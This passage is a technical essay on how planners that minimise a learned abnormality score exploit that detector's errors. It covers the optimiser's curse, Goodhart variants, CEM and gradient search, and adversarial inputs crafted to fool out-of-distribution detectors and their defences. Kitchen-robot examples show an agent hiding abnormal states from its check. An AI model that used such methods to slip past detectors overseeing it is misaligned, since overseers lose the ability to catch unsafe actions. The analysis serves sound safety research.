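Suppose the planner compares n plans. Plan i has the abnormality score

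Aᵢ = Vᵢ + eᵢ,

where Vᵢ is its true abnormality, meaning the score that a detector without errors would give it, and eᵢ is the detector's error. A negative error makes a plan look more normal than it is. Assume that the error averages zero for every plan, and leave task cost aside for the moment, so that the planner simply picks the lowest score.

The picked plan's error is still negative on average. Call the picked plan p and the plan that is truly most normal q. Then A_p ≤ A_q, because the planner picked p, and V_p ≥ V_q, because no plan is more normal than q. It follows that

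e_p = A_p − V_p ≤ A_q − V_q = e_q.

The errors don't affect which plan is truly most normal, so e_q averages zero and e_p averages zero or less. This is the proof Ben-Haim (2019) gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, adapted from a maximum to a minimum. Smith and Winkler (2006) coined the name in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about decision analysts. An analyst who always recommends the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. When the options are equally good and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the average disappointment is 0.85σ for three options and 1.54σ for ten.

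Errors do less harm when all the options share them. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent and we choose the option with the higher estimate, that estimate is too high three times out of four. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. For a planner, σ therefore has to measure the part of the detector's error that varies from plan to plan, because scoring every plan five points too low doesn't change which plan the planner chooses.

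### How the error grows with the number of plans

For Gaussian errors, a short argument limits how far the picked plan's score can fall below its true abnormality on average. For any t > 0,

exp(t E[maxᵢ(−eᵢ)]) ≤ E[exp(t maxᵢ(−eᵢ))] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(−t eᵢ)] = n exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials). The second replaces the largest of n positive terms with their sum, and the last uses the standard formula for a Gaussian. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

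E[maxᵢ(−eᵢ)] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot planners that search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which scores 9,000 candidates for each plan. At n = 9,000, the bound is about 4.3σ, and the actual average for independent errors is about 3.8σ. A thousand times as many candidates would raise the bound only to 5.7σ.

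That slow growth can be misleading because a detector's errors are rarely the same size everywhere. Its training data constrain its scores much less on strange plans than on ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary plans have a true abnormality of 2 and the detector's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5, while strange plans have a true abnormality of 12 and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. If the planner compares equal numbers of each and the errors are independent, the lowest scores it finds are on average as follows.

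| Plans of each kind | Lowest score among ordinary plans | Lowest score among strange plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

The planner nearly always picks an ordinary plan when it searches a thousand plans of each kind, but almost always picks a strange one when it searches a million of each. The detector hasn't changed, and the strange plans are as abnormal as before. Both columns fall as the search gets larger, but the strange plans' column falls six times as fast because the detector's errors on those plans are six times as large.

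### A detector that misses one plan in 10,000

A detector could be right almost always and badly wrong on rare occasions, rather than having Gaussian errors of every size. Suppose it gives a high score to all but 1 in 10,000 abnormal plans, and a planner uses it to score 9,000 abnormal plans. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. The chance would be about 10% for 1,000 plans and over 99.9% for 90,000.

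Independence is a poor assumption here because similar plans tend to get similar scores. If the 9,000 plans were 90 groups of 100 near-copies, with one score for each group, the chance of any miss would drop to 0.9%. The average number of missed plans would still be 0.9, because each missed group would contain 100 plans. Clustering therefore makes a miss less likely for a planner that draws plans at random, but it also means that misses form regions, which a planner that adapts its search can reach more easily than a single point.

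The calculation also applies the test-set rate of 1 in 10,000 to the planner's candidates. A planner that uses the scores of one batch to choose the next does not sample from the test set, so its rate may be much higher. A trained detector is also a fixed function, so if it misses a plan once, it will miss the same plan every time. A robot that faces much the same dinner table every evening could therefore repeat one miss indefinitely.

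### When the planner prefers a missed plan

A planner that finds a missed plan does not necessarily choose it. The kitchen robot minimises task cost plus λ times the summed abnormality score, so it prefers a missed plan m to the best normal plan k only if

c_m + λA_m < c_k + λA_k.

This can hold, and the detector's mistake can matter, only if m, the abnormal plan, takes less effort than k, the normal plan, or has a lower score. Putting dirty plates in the cupboard met both conditions. Suppose the detector also failed to flag a plan in which the robot washes the plates and then balances them on the ceiling lamp. That plan takes more effort than putting them away, so the planner would choose it only if it scored lower than the normal plan.

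Whether a score can go lower than that depends on its form. In McCarthy's logic, an aspect of a thing is either abnormal or not, so once nothing is abnormal, no solution can do better. A graded score can usually fall below the level of ordinary states. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian measurements, a robot that has finished its work could still lower its score by about 500 by pushing every measurement to its average. Densities can be arbitrarily high, so a negative log-density may have no lower limit. Reconstruction errors, distances and ensemble disagreement cannot fall below zero, but ordinary states score above zero, so these scores can also be lowered.

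A designer can restore the floor by replacing A(s) with max(A(s) − τ, 0), where τ is a value that, say, 95% of recorded normal states score below. The robot then gains almost nothing by making a normal kitchen more average. But the floor doesn't stop it from choosing an abnormal plan with a lower task cost. The dirty plates and the clean ones would both score zero, so the robot would choose the dirty ones.

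A floor doesn't stop the planner from selecting errors either. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that even when an agent settles for a barely acceptable option, that option turns out worse than estimated more often than better, because options with favourable errors are more likely to pass. The strange plans in the table above have a true abnormality of 12, so any that pass a threshold of 2 have an error of −10 or lower.

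### Random sampling, CEM and gradient descent

The number of plans measures the strength of a search only when the planner draws them blindly, and most planners do not. To compare the methods, take a plan made of 100 numbers, such as the settings of two motors over 50 steps. At the start, each number is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let x be the sum of the numbers divided by 10, so x also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a random plan. Suppose that as x rises from zero, true abnormality rises by one point per unit while the detector's error falls by two. The detector's score then falls by one point per unit, so the plans that look most normal are the abnormal ones at large x.

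Random sampling draws all its plans from the starting distribution, predicts their outcomes with the world model, scores them and returns the plan with the lowest score. The scores don't affect which plans it draws, so it finds a missed abnormality only by chance. In this example, the best of 9,000 random plans has an x of about 3.8.

CEM works in rounds. In the version that Jia and colleagues tested, each round does the following:

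1. It draws 300 plans from a Gaussian distribution.
2. It scores them and keeps the ten cheapest.
3. It moves the centre of the distribution to the average of those ten and resets the spread to match theirs.

After 30 rounds, CEM returns the final centre. In the example, the ten lowest-scoring plans of the first round have an average x of about 2.2. Each of the 100 numbers has shifted by only 0.22, so the next 300 plans spread almost as widely around the new centre as the first 300 did around the old one. Their ten lowest-scoring plans have an average x of more than 4. With 600 plans, CEM has already reached a higher x than random sampling did with 9,000. It did not need to draw a missed plan in the first round, because the scores sloped down towards the missed region.

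Narrow regions that the detector misses are harder for CEM to exploit. CEM averages ten plans to set the next centre, so if only one of them falls in such a region, the average may lie outside it. The 4.3σ bound does not strictly apply to CEM, because it assumes that the candidates are fixed independently of the detector's errors. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their bounds as predictions for CEM rather than guarantees.

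Gradient descent needs only one plan at a time. It calculates how the objective would change with each action, using derivatives that run backwards through the detector and the world model, and then changes all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The slope of the score is

∇A = ∇V + ∇e,

and the calculation yields only the sum. Wherever the detector's error falls more steeply than true abnormality rises, each step makes the plan more abnormal. In the example, gradient descent moves straight along x and reaches 3.8 by changing each number by 0.38, a total distance of 3.8. A random plan typically lies at a distance of 10 from the starting centre, but nearly all of that distance is in directions that do not affect the score.

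*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes the same comparison for a linear image classifier. If random noise of size 5.54 causes an error 1% of the time, there must be an error only 0.23 from the original image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of about 3,000 pixel values, but only its component at right angles to the decision boundary affects the classification. That component also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a 1% error rate puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. A detector that does well under random testing may therefore miss an abnormal state very close to a normal one, in a direction that random tests hardly ever take.

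Gradient descent stops where the objective is lower than at all nearby points, so it cannot reach an isolated miss surrounded by high scores, though random sampling could still find one.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a planner that minimises an abnormality score, though the adversarial mechanism fits this case least well.

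**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. This is the optimiser's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure avoids it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest kind to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes". Smith and Winkler proposed the same remedy, which is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose the planner expects strange plans to have a true abnormality of 12, give or take 1, and knows that their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 3. For a strange plan that scores −2.6, its revised estimate is

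12 + [1² / (1² + 3²)] × (−2.6 − 12) = 10.5,

so it would not pick that plan. But the planner can make this correction only if it already knows that the plan is strange, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. If it treats all plans as having the same prior and the same error size, the correction makes its expectations more realistic and leaves the ranking unchanged.

**Extremal** failures occur when selection pushes the state into a region where the learned relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation that worked near the data, as with the linear autoencoder that gives zero error far outside its training range. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A robot's force sensor could have the same fault and register a crushing grip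 as a firm one. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) describe what may be both kinds in a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. Its planner searched for plans that scored well on a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of episodes. When a program made the comparisons, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that was absent from the data, and the learned reward for the episode rose as the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose interpreted this as the extremal kind. When a person made the comparisons, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the learned reward for the episode fell along with the true return. They interpreted this as the optimiser's curse, in which plans look good when the planner picks them but turn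 out worse as it replans. They do not claim to have proven either mechanism.

A **causal** failure occurs when the proxy and the goal appear together in the data because of how people bring them about, and the agent's action breaks that connection. In the household recordings, the plates in the cupboard are always clean because somebody washed them first. The robot can put plates there without washing them, which changes the score but not how clean they are. Sweeping broken glass under the rug instead alters the camera image, which is an intermediate step between the state of the kitchen and the score. Unlike the regressional and extremal kinds, this failure does not require anyone to have misjudged the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

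**Adversarial.** An agent with its own goals exploits the designer's measure. A planner has no goal beyond the objective it receives, but Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related case that closely matches its situation. They call it the "non-causal cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this case, the designer adds a measure to the agent's existing goal, and the agent's optimisation then produces regressional or extremal failures. The kitchen robot's objective has this form, with λA added to the task cost. A fully adversarial agent would also have to account for how people use the score, for instance by knowing that they review only the highest-scoring evenings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect such behaviour in its experiments, because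 the language models were not capable enough, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

Yudkowsky, one of the researchers behind the "conservative concepts" agenda, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. According to his essay of that name, a powerful agent that neutrally optimises a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates the true value. In the essay's example, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates off by about $2, and five lose $20 each, with estimates off by about $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. The essay also discusses keeping the agent within a conservative boundary around approved examples, as the detector in the kitchen is meant to do. This would help by shrinking the space the agent searches, but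 the agent may then find any errors in how the boundary is defined.

According to the essay, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. Mind (2017), in a comment titled *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, suggested one common setting that meets them. If a neural network estimates the features that people value, and the agent can manipulate the network's input, then maximising the estimate is the problem of adversarial examples.

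### When small errors do little harm

If the detector is accurate enough, the planner's loss is small. The inequality A_p ≤ A_q implies that V_p − V_q ≤ e_q − e_p. Averaging both sides shows that, for Gaussian errors and candidates fixed in advance, the picked plan is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) more abnormal than the most normal plan available. Jia and colleagues state a looser bound, twice as large. The argument still works when task cost is included, because task cost adds the same amount to a plan's score and to its true value. With λ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 9,000 plans, the average loss is at most 0.43 points. In the kitchen example, washing up beat sweeping everything into the bin by 3 points, so errors of this size would rarely reverse that choice.

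Clear differences between the options' true values also reduce the average disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculate it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
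| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction weakens this argument somewhat. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at Δ = 1.

A choice can also fall short of its proxy score and still have been the best one given what the agent knew. *All I know is Goodhart* shows that if an agent knows only that its proxy's errors are symmetric, those errors cancel in its calculation of expected value, and it maximises the proxy exactly as if there were no errors. *Goodhart's Curse* makes a similar point about a proxy and a goal that are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated. The goal will fall short of the proxy, but picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy.

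Jia and colleagues tested planners on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. With one world model, CEM failed in 34 of 96 episodes. In 29 of those failures, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than any candidate CEM had tried, so CEM would have preferred that solution if it had found it. Quadrupling the number of candidates per round raised the number of successes from 62 to 70. On tasks where the model's errors were larger, however, more search mostly lowered the predicted cost without improving the outcome. Bakshi and Bose found that hard search against a learned reward also improved the true return on a window-opening task, from 295 to between 375 and 392.

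The reassurance depends on the distribution of the errors as well as their standard deviation. A detector could be exactly right about 9,999 abnormal plans in 10,000 and score the remaining one 100 points too low. The standard deviation of its errors would be only 1 point, so the Gaussian bound for 9,000 plans would allow an average error of 4.3 points in the picked plan, but a planner that finds the miss gets an error of 100 points. Bakshi and Bose prove that if nothing is known about the errors except their standard deviation, the error in the best of n plans can be as large as σ√(n − 1), which is about 95σ for 9,000 plans. Testing is a slow way to rule out such misses, because someone would have to check about 30,000 abnormal plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

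El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show more generally that the result of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise this and later work as suggesting that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. They argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, because nobody can write down the true goal. The problem is slightly easier for a household detector, since people can inspect a plan and judge whether it is abnormal, but they would still have to find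 the rare large errors.

σ must also be measured on the plans that the planner generates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimisation can exploit the errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data. Bakshi and Bose compared scorers' accuracy on labelled data with their accuracy on the planner's proposals. One of their drawer-opening scorers ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the proposals. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals. Disagreement within an ensemble was not a reliable substitute for measuring σ on the proposals. It underestimated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share some mistakes.

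## Inputs optimised to fool anomaly detectors

The best-known adversarial examples are images that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gives them the wrong label. When the target is a detector, the label does not matter. The search starts from an abnormal image x and changes it until its abnormality score is low:

minimise A(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε keeps the image looking the same, so it is still abnormal. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1/255 lets each value change by one level, which people can't see. The attack uses the robot planner's objective without the task cost, and changes pixels instead of actions. Researchers mostly study these attacks for security, where an attacker wants to get something past a filter, but their experiments also measure how far a search can push a detector's score below its benchmark level.

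### Small changes to pixels

In early tests, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (*Better the Devil you Know*, 2019) attacked detectors including ODIN, which scores an image by a classifier's confidence after softening the confidences and adjusting the image slightly. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that passed 95% of normal images, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images in every abnormal collection. After gradient descent changed each pixel value by up to 16 levels, ODIN missed 97.4% of the photographs from ImageNet. With a limit of 8 levels, it missed 68.8%.

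In two cases, the detector caught most of the optimised images. ODIN missed only 4.2% of those that started as random noise, but it missed nearly all of them when used with a different network. A second detector, trained to give artificial outliers equal confidence in every class, missed at most 47.5% of any collection. Removing the limit on how much the images could be changed did not bring its miss rate close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this detector's gradients were uninformative. If so, there may have been low-scoring images that the search could not find.

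Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a detector. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel value by at most one level. Their best detector for CIFAR-10 combined ODIN with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be equally confident in every class when shown any of a large set of unrelated images. At a threshold that passed 95% of normal images, it missed an average of 4.17% of unaltered outliers across six image collections. After the attack it missed 99.02%, though the same kind of detector missed only 14.14% when the normal images were traffic signs.

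The 99.02% figure overstates the danger from a planner because Chen and colleagues also altered the normal images to look abnormal. Passing 95% of those images requires a looser threshold, which lets more outliers through. A planner lowers the scores of its own plans without raising those of normal states.

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) altered only the outliers. He tested detectors built on a Vision Transformer, a large network pretrained on a very large image collection. The normal images came from CIFAR-100 and the outliers from the similar CIFAR-10 collection. Before the attack, the best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.98, above a human benchmark of about 0.96. The table gives the AUROC before and after he changed each pixel value in 128 outliers by at most one level.

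| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 0.95 | below 0.10 |

The relative distance is an image's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the normal data. The detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares how well an image fits the names of the normal classes with how well it fits the names of the abnormal ones.

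Fort also attacked an ensemble of two networks by lowering their average score. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell to about 0.55 for each network alone and to 0.69 for the ensemble. With the relative distance, the ensemble's AUROC was still 0.79 after the attack. The two networks therefore shared only some of their errors, and an attacker had to use part of the permitted change on each.

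The attack also worked on outliers that were easy to detect. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100 photographs, and the Mahalanobis detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.99, but the same attack reduced this to 0.34. Fort took this as weak evidence that very different outliers may be easier to disguise than similar ones.

### Training on altered outliers

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, a search alters the training images within the limit ε to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered images.

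The success of the search depends on which images it alters. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a classifier that had trained on altered CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes limited to 8 levels. They could make it give a label of their choice for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images but for 87.9% of noise images. The training had improved robustness mostly around normal data, where a detector doesn't need to give high abnormality scores. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a detector, ALOE, on altered versions of both normal images and outliers. In the CIFAR-10 test, ALOE combined with ODIN missed 41.59% of altered outliers, compared with 99.02% for the earlier detector. It did about as well as the earlier detector on unaltered images. But when CIFAR-100 was the normal collection, it still missed 88.50% of altered outliers.

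More recent detectors do better against these inputs, but their performance still drops considerably. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains a network to label normal images correctly and to give outliers equal confidence in every class. Extra terms in the training objective penalise any change in the network's output when a search alters a normal image or an outlier. Adversarial training also tends to widen the margin around each class too far, which reduces accuracy on unaltered images, so the objective includes another term to counteract this.

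They compared HALO with earlier detectors on CIFAR-10, using attacks limited to 8 levels and adapted to each detector's score. The AUROCs below are averages over six collections of outliers. The last column covers attacks that alter only the outliers, which is the case closest to planning.

| Detector | Altered images in training | Unaltered outliers | Altered outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 0.97 | 0.01 |
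| TRADES | Normal images | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| ATOM | Outliers | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ATD | Both | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| HALO | Both | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Outlier exposure ranks almost every altered outlier as more normal than a real CIFAR-10 image. HALO does so about a fifth of the time, but the trade-off is a lower AUROC on unaltered outliers. HALO also does worse than its average on CIFAR-100, the collection most like the normal images, where its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.68. This case is the most similar to the greasy plates in the cupboard.

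ALOE does far worse here than in the earlier tests, where its AUROC under attack was 0.91. Much of the gap probably comes from the limit on changes to the input, which is eight times as large here. Any claim that a detector is robust should specify both the size of change it withstands and the strength of the search used to test it. An attack can show that low-scoring outliers exist, but it can't rule them out, because a better attack might find some that it missed.

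### What a certificate covers

A certificate bounds what every attack could achieve, so it does not depend on any particular attack. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, a training method that produces such bounds for a classifier's confidence.

The method carries a range through the network in place of a single value. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest possible output is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. The smallest value inside the brackets is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) = −0.1, so the smallest output is 0. The next layer takes the range 0 to 0.9 as input, and the process repeats up to the last layer, where the ranges give an upper limit on the confidence in any class. This limit may be higher than the true maximum, since it combines extremes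 that cannot occur together, but it is never lower. During training, GOOD lowers this limit for a large set of outliers.

In one example, a detector trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no chimpanzees, received a photograph of a chimpanzee. The certificate guaranteed that the detector's confidence would stay below 22.7% for every image whose pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, were each within 0.01 of the photograph's. Equal confidence in all ten classes would be 10% each.

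Certificates like this one also guarantee a minimum AUROC under any attack within the limit. With house numbers as the normal images and CIFAR-10 photographs as the abnormal ones, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.98 at a limit of 0.03. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as abnormal, the version of GOOD that Bitterwolf and colleagues preferred had an AUROC of 0.86 on unaltered images, but a guarantee of only 0.42 at a limit of 0.01. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.92 on unaltered images and 0.11 under attack, with no guarantee.

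Certificates also need a gap between normal and abnormal states, much like Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee. The outliers used to train GOOD included some photographs of CIFAR-10 classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues required certificates for all the outliers, the network's confidence on normal images fell too, and the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images dropped to 0.70. They got better results by requiring certificates for only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch.

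The certificate also covers only small pixel changes to outliers that somebody has tested. The certificate for the chimpanzee photograph does not bound the score of a photograph of another chimpanzee, or of the same photograph turned by ten degrees, which changes many pixel values by far more than 0.01.

### Detection and classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt that detection is an easy defence against adversarial examples. Suppose a system that can either label an image or reject it labels a normal image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. One can then use it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes to x of up to ε/2.

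Given an altered image x̂, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the first system accepts, and returns the label the first system gives that image. The search always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the first system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. The search would take far too long to run, but in principle it turns a detector that is robust up to distance ε into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. Researchers have found robust classifiers hard to build, so robust detectors are probably hard to build too.

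This argument concerns normal images altered to change their label, while the kitchen detector has to recognise states that were abnormal to begin with. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems. They argue that a slightly altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog and should count as normal. The CIFAR-10 detectors they tested flagged at most 13% of such images.

GOOD also suggests that the kitchen detector's problem may be the easier of the two, at least in that certification reduces accuracy less. The preferred version still labelled 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a classifier with certified labels, trained with a similar bounding technique, reached 71.2% at a slightly smaller limit. GOOD only has to keep the confidence low around outliers and doesn't have to keep the label fixed around every normal image. But its guarantee of 0.42 on CIFAR-100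 shows that certified detection remains hard when the outliers resemble the normal data. Tramèr's reduction therefore doesn't establish how hard the planner's problem is.

### Searching a generator instead of pixels

A planner doesn't alter pixels. It chooses among a limited set of changes that mean something, such as where to put a plate. The closest experiment on detectors is by Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They replaced the pixel changes δ with a short list of numbers z, and a generator g that turns the list into an image:

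minimise A(g(z)) over all permitted z.

Three generators produced the images. The first uses five numbers to rotate, shift, scale and shear an existing outlier. The second uses four to adjust an outlier's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third, a StyleGAN2 network trained on a collection of outliers, turns 64 numbers into a new image of the same kind, such as a synthetic photo of a house number. All the resulting images should still be outliers, however low their outlier scores.

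The search used no gradients. At each of 2,000 steps, it made a small random change to z, scored the new image and used the score to decide whether to keep the change. It sometimes kept changes that raised the score, which helped it leave places where an ordinary local search got stuck. Each run returned the image with the lowest score. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, and the outliers in this table are house numbers. The second column shows a pixel attack with a limit of 0.01, which also used no gradients.

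| Detector | Unaltered | Pixels | Rotation and shift | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

Four of these detectors perform almost equally well on unaltered images but very differently under search. Robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to another. ATOM, which was trained on altered outliers, is barely affected by the pixel attack but does no better than plain outlier exposure against StyleGAN2. GOOD's AUROC falls to 0.565 when the search can rotate and shift the image. Its certificates are still valid, but the rotated images are outside the region they cover.

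The failures also follow recognisable patterns. The Mahalanobis detector gave low scores to images with pink or cyan colours, and another detector gave them to photographs of blonde women. For three weak detectors (Glow, PixelCNN++ and a plain autoencoder), the search produced blurry images with large areas of one colour. Density models were already known to score such images as normal, so the search rediscovered this weakness using only the scores.

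CSI was the most robust on house numbers. It learns its features without labels, by comparing images with transformed copies of themselves. Yoon and colleagues think it probably resisted the rotation and colour searches because it was trained with similar transformations. It did not keep this advantage when faces were the outliers, where its AUROC fell from 0.890 on real photographs to 0.484 against StyleGAN2.

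Outliers that fooled one detector often failed to fool another of a different design. CSI detected the worst outliers for the outlier-exposure detector, and vice versa. Detectors of similar design shared more of their failures. A designer could therefore check a planner's plan with a second detector of a different design that the planner does not optimise against. Adding the second score to the objective would give weaker protection, because the planner would then search for plans that both detectors score as normal, much as Fort's attack optimised against his ensemble.

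The StyleGAN2 column is harder to interpret for two reasons. The comparison is with real house numbers, so part of the fall could come from the generator's quirks rather than from the search. The search also sometimes reached lists of numbers that StyleGAN2 turned into something like noise, which did not happen when it generated images freely. Yoon and colleagues kept those images because they were clearly not normal. A world model could fail in the same way if a planner searched among actions for which the model's predictions are meaningless.

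### Pixel control and reachable states

F(a) is the state that the world model predicts after plan a. The planner minimises A(F(a)) plus the task cost. A(F(a)) has the same form as A(g(z)), with the world model as the generator. The pixel attacks differ from planning in some ways that make them more powerful and in one way that makes them less powerful.

An attacker who controls pixels can change each one independently, by up to a small amount ε. If the score is roughly linear over such changes, with slope gᵢ in pixel value i, the attacker can shift every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, for a total reduction of up to ε Σ|gᵢ|. A robot that moves a plate changes thousands of pixels together, and their effects on the score partly cancel.

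Fort measured something close to this. His network took images of 384 × 384 pixels, enlarged from 32 × 32 originals. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.41 when the attack could change every pixel of the enlarged image, but was still 0.93 when the attack could change only the original pixels, with the same limit. Each original pixel corresponds to a block of 144 enlarged ones, which all change together. If the slopes within a block have equal sizes and random signs, changing the block together moves the score by only about ten times one slope, while changing each pixel separately could move it by 144 times. The attack on the original pixels would then be about a fifteenth as effective.

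Low resolution does not protect a detector by itself, since Chen and colleagues also used 32 × 32 images and their detectors failed at the same limit. Their network took images at that size directly, so the attacker controlled every number it received. In Fort's second test, the attacker could not produce the fine patterns to which the network was most sensitive. A robot usually cannot produce them either, so the near-total failures at a change of one level poorly predict what a planner will find.

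Some adversarial patterns still work when a camera captures them in the physical world. Sehwag and colleagues printed altered signs that a traffic-sign system classified as the attacker's chosen sign in 95.2% of trials. That system was a classifier, not an anomaly detector, and the experimenters chose what to print. A kitchen robot would need a way to produce such a pattern, and its planner would need to rate the benefit above the effort.

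The planner, however, has no limit ε. It can move a plate across the room, and Yoon and colleagues likewise allowed large changes of a few kinds. Their results show that fine control of pixels is unnecessary, since changing four or five numbers was enough to lower most detectors' AUROC substantially. Gradients are unnecessary too, so a planner that uses only scores, such as CEM, could find misses of this kind. But the searches in the pixel and generator experiments were long. A single run of 2,000 steps is well within the 9,000 candidates of the CEM planners described earlier, but each AUROC comes from 5,000 such runs.

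All these experiments also start with outliers and allow only changes that leave them abnormal, so every large fall in the score means the detector has missed an abnormal state. A planning agent can also lower the score by making the state normal, as when a robot facing a cupboard of greasy plates washes them. The experiments measure how low an abnormal state can score, but whether a planner chooses that state depends on how its score compares with those of the normal states the planner could reach.

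Yoon and colleagues took the lowest score found in 1,000 runs with StyleGAN2, which covered about two million images, and counted how many of 10,000 normal test images scored lower. For house numbers, the count was 6,866 with CSI and 1,522 with ATOM. It was zero with two other detectors, SNGP and CEDA, although both had an AUROC of about 0.99 on unaltered images.

The consequences depend on how the planner uses the score. Suppose it adds the score to its cost and can reach twenty normal states, which score like random images from the test set. With ATOM, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them scores lower than the worst outlier, in which case the planner would choose the outlier only if it saved task cost. With SNGP or CEDA, the outlier would score lower than all twenty, so the planner would choose it even if it saved no task cost. A planner that only rejects states above a threshold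 benefits less from a better detector. A threshold that passes 95% of normal images would admit the worst outlier even with CSI, and excluding it would mean rejecting about 31% of normal images.

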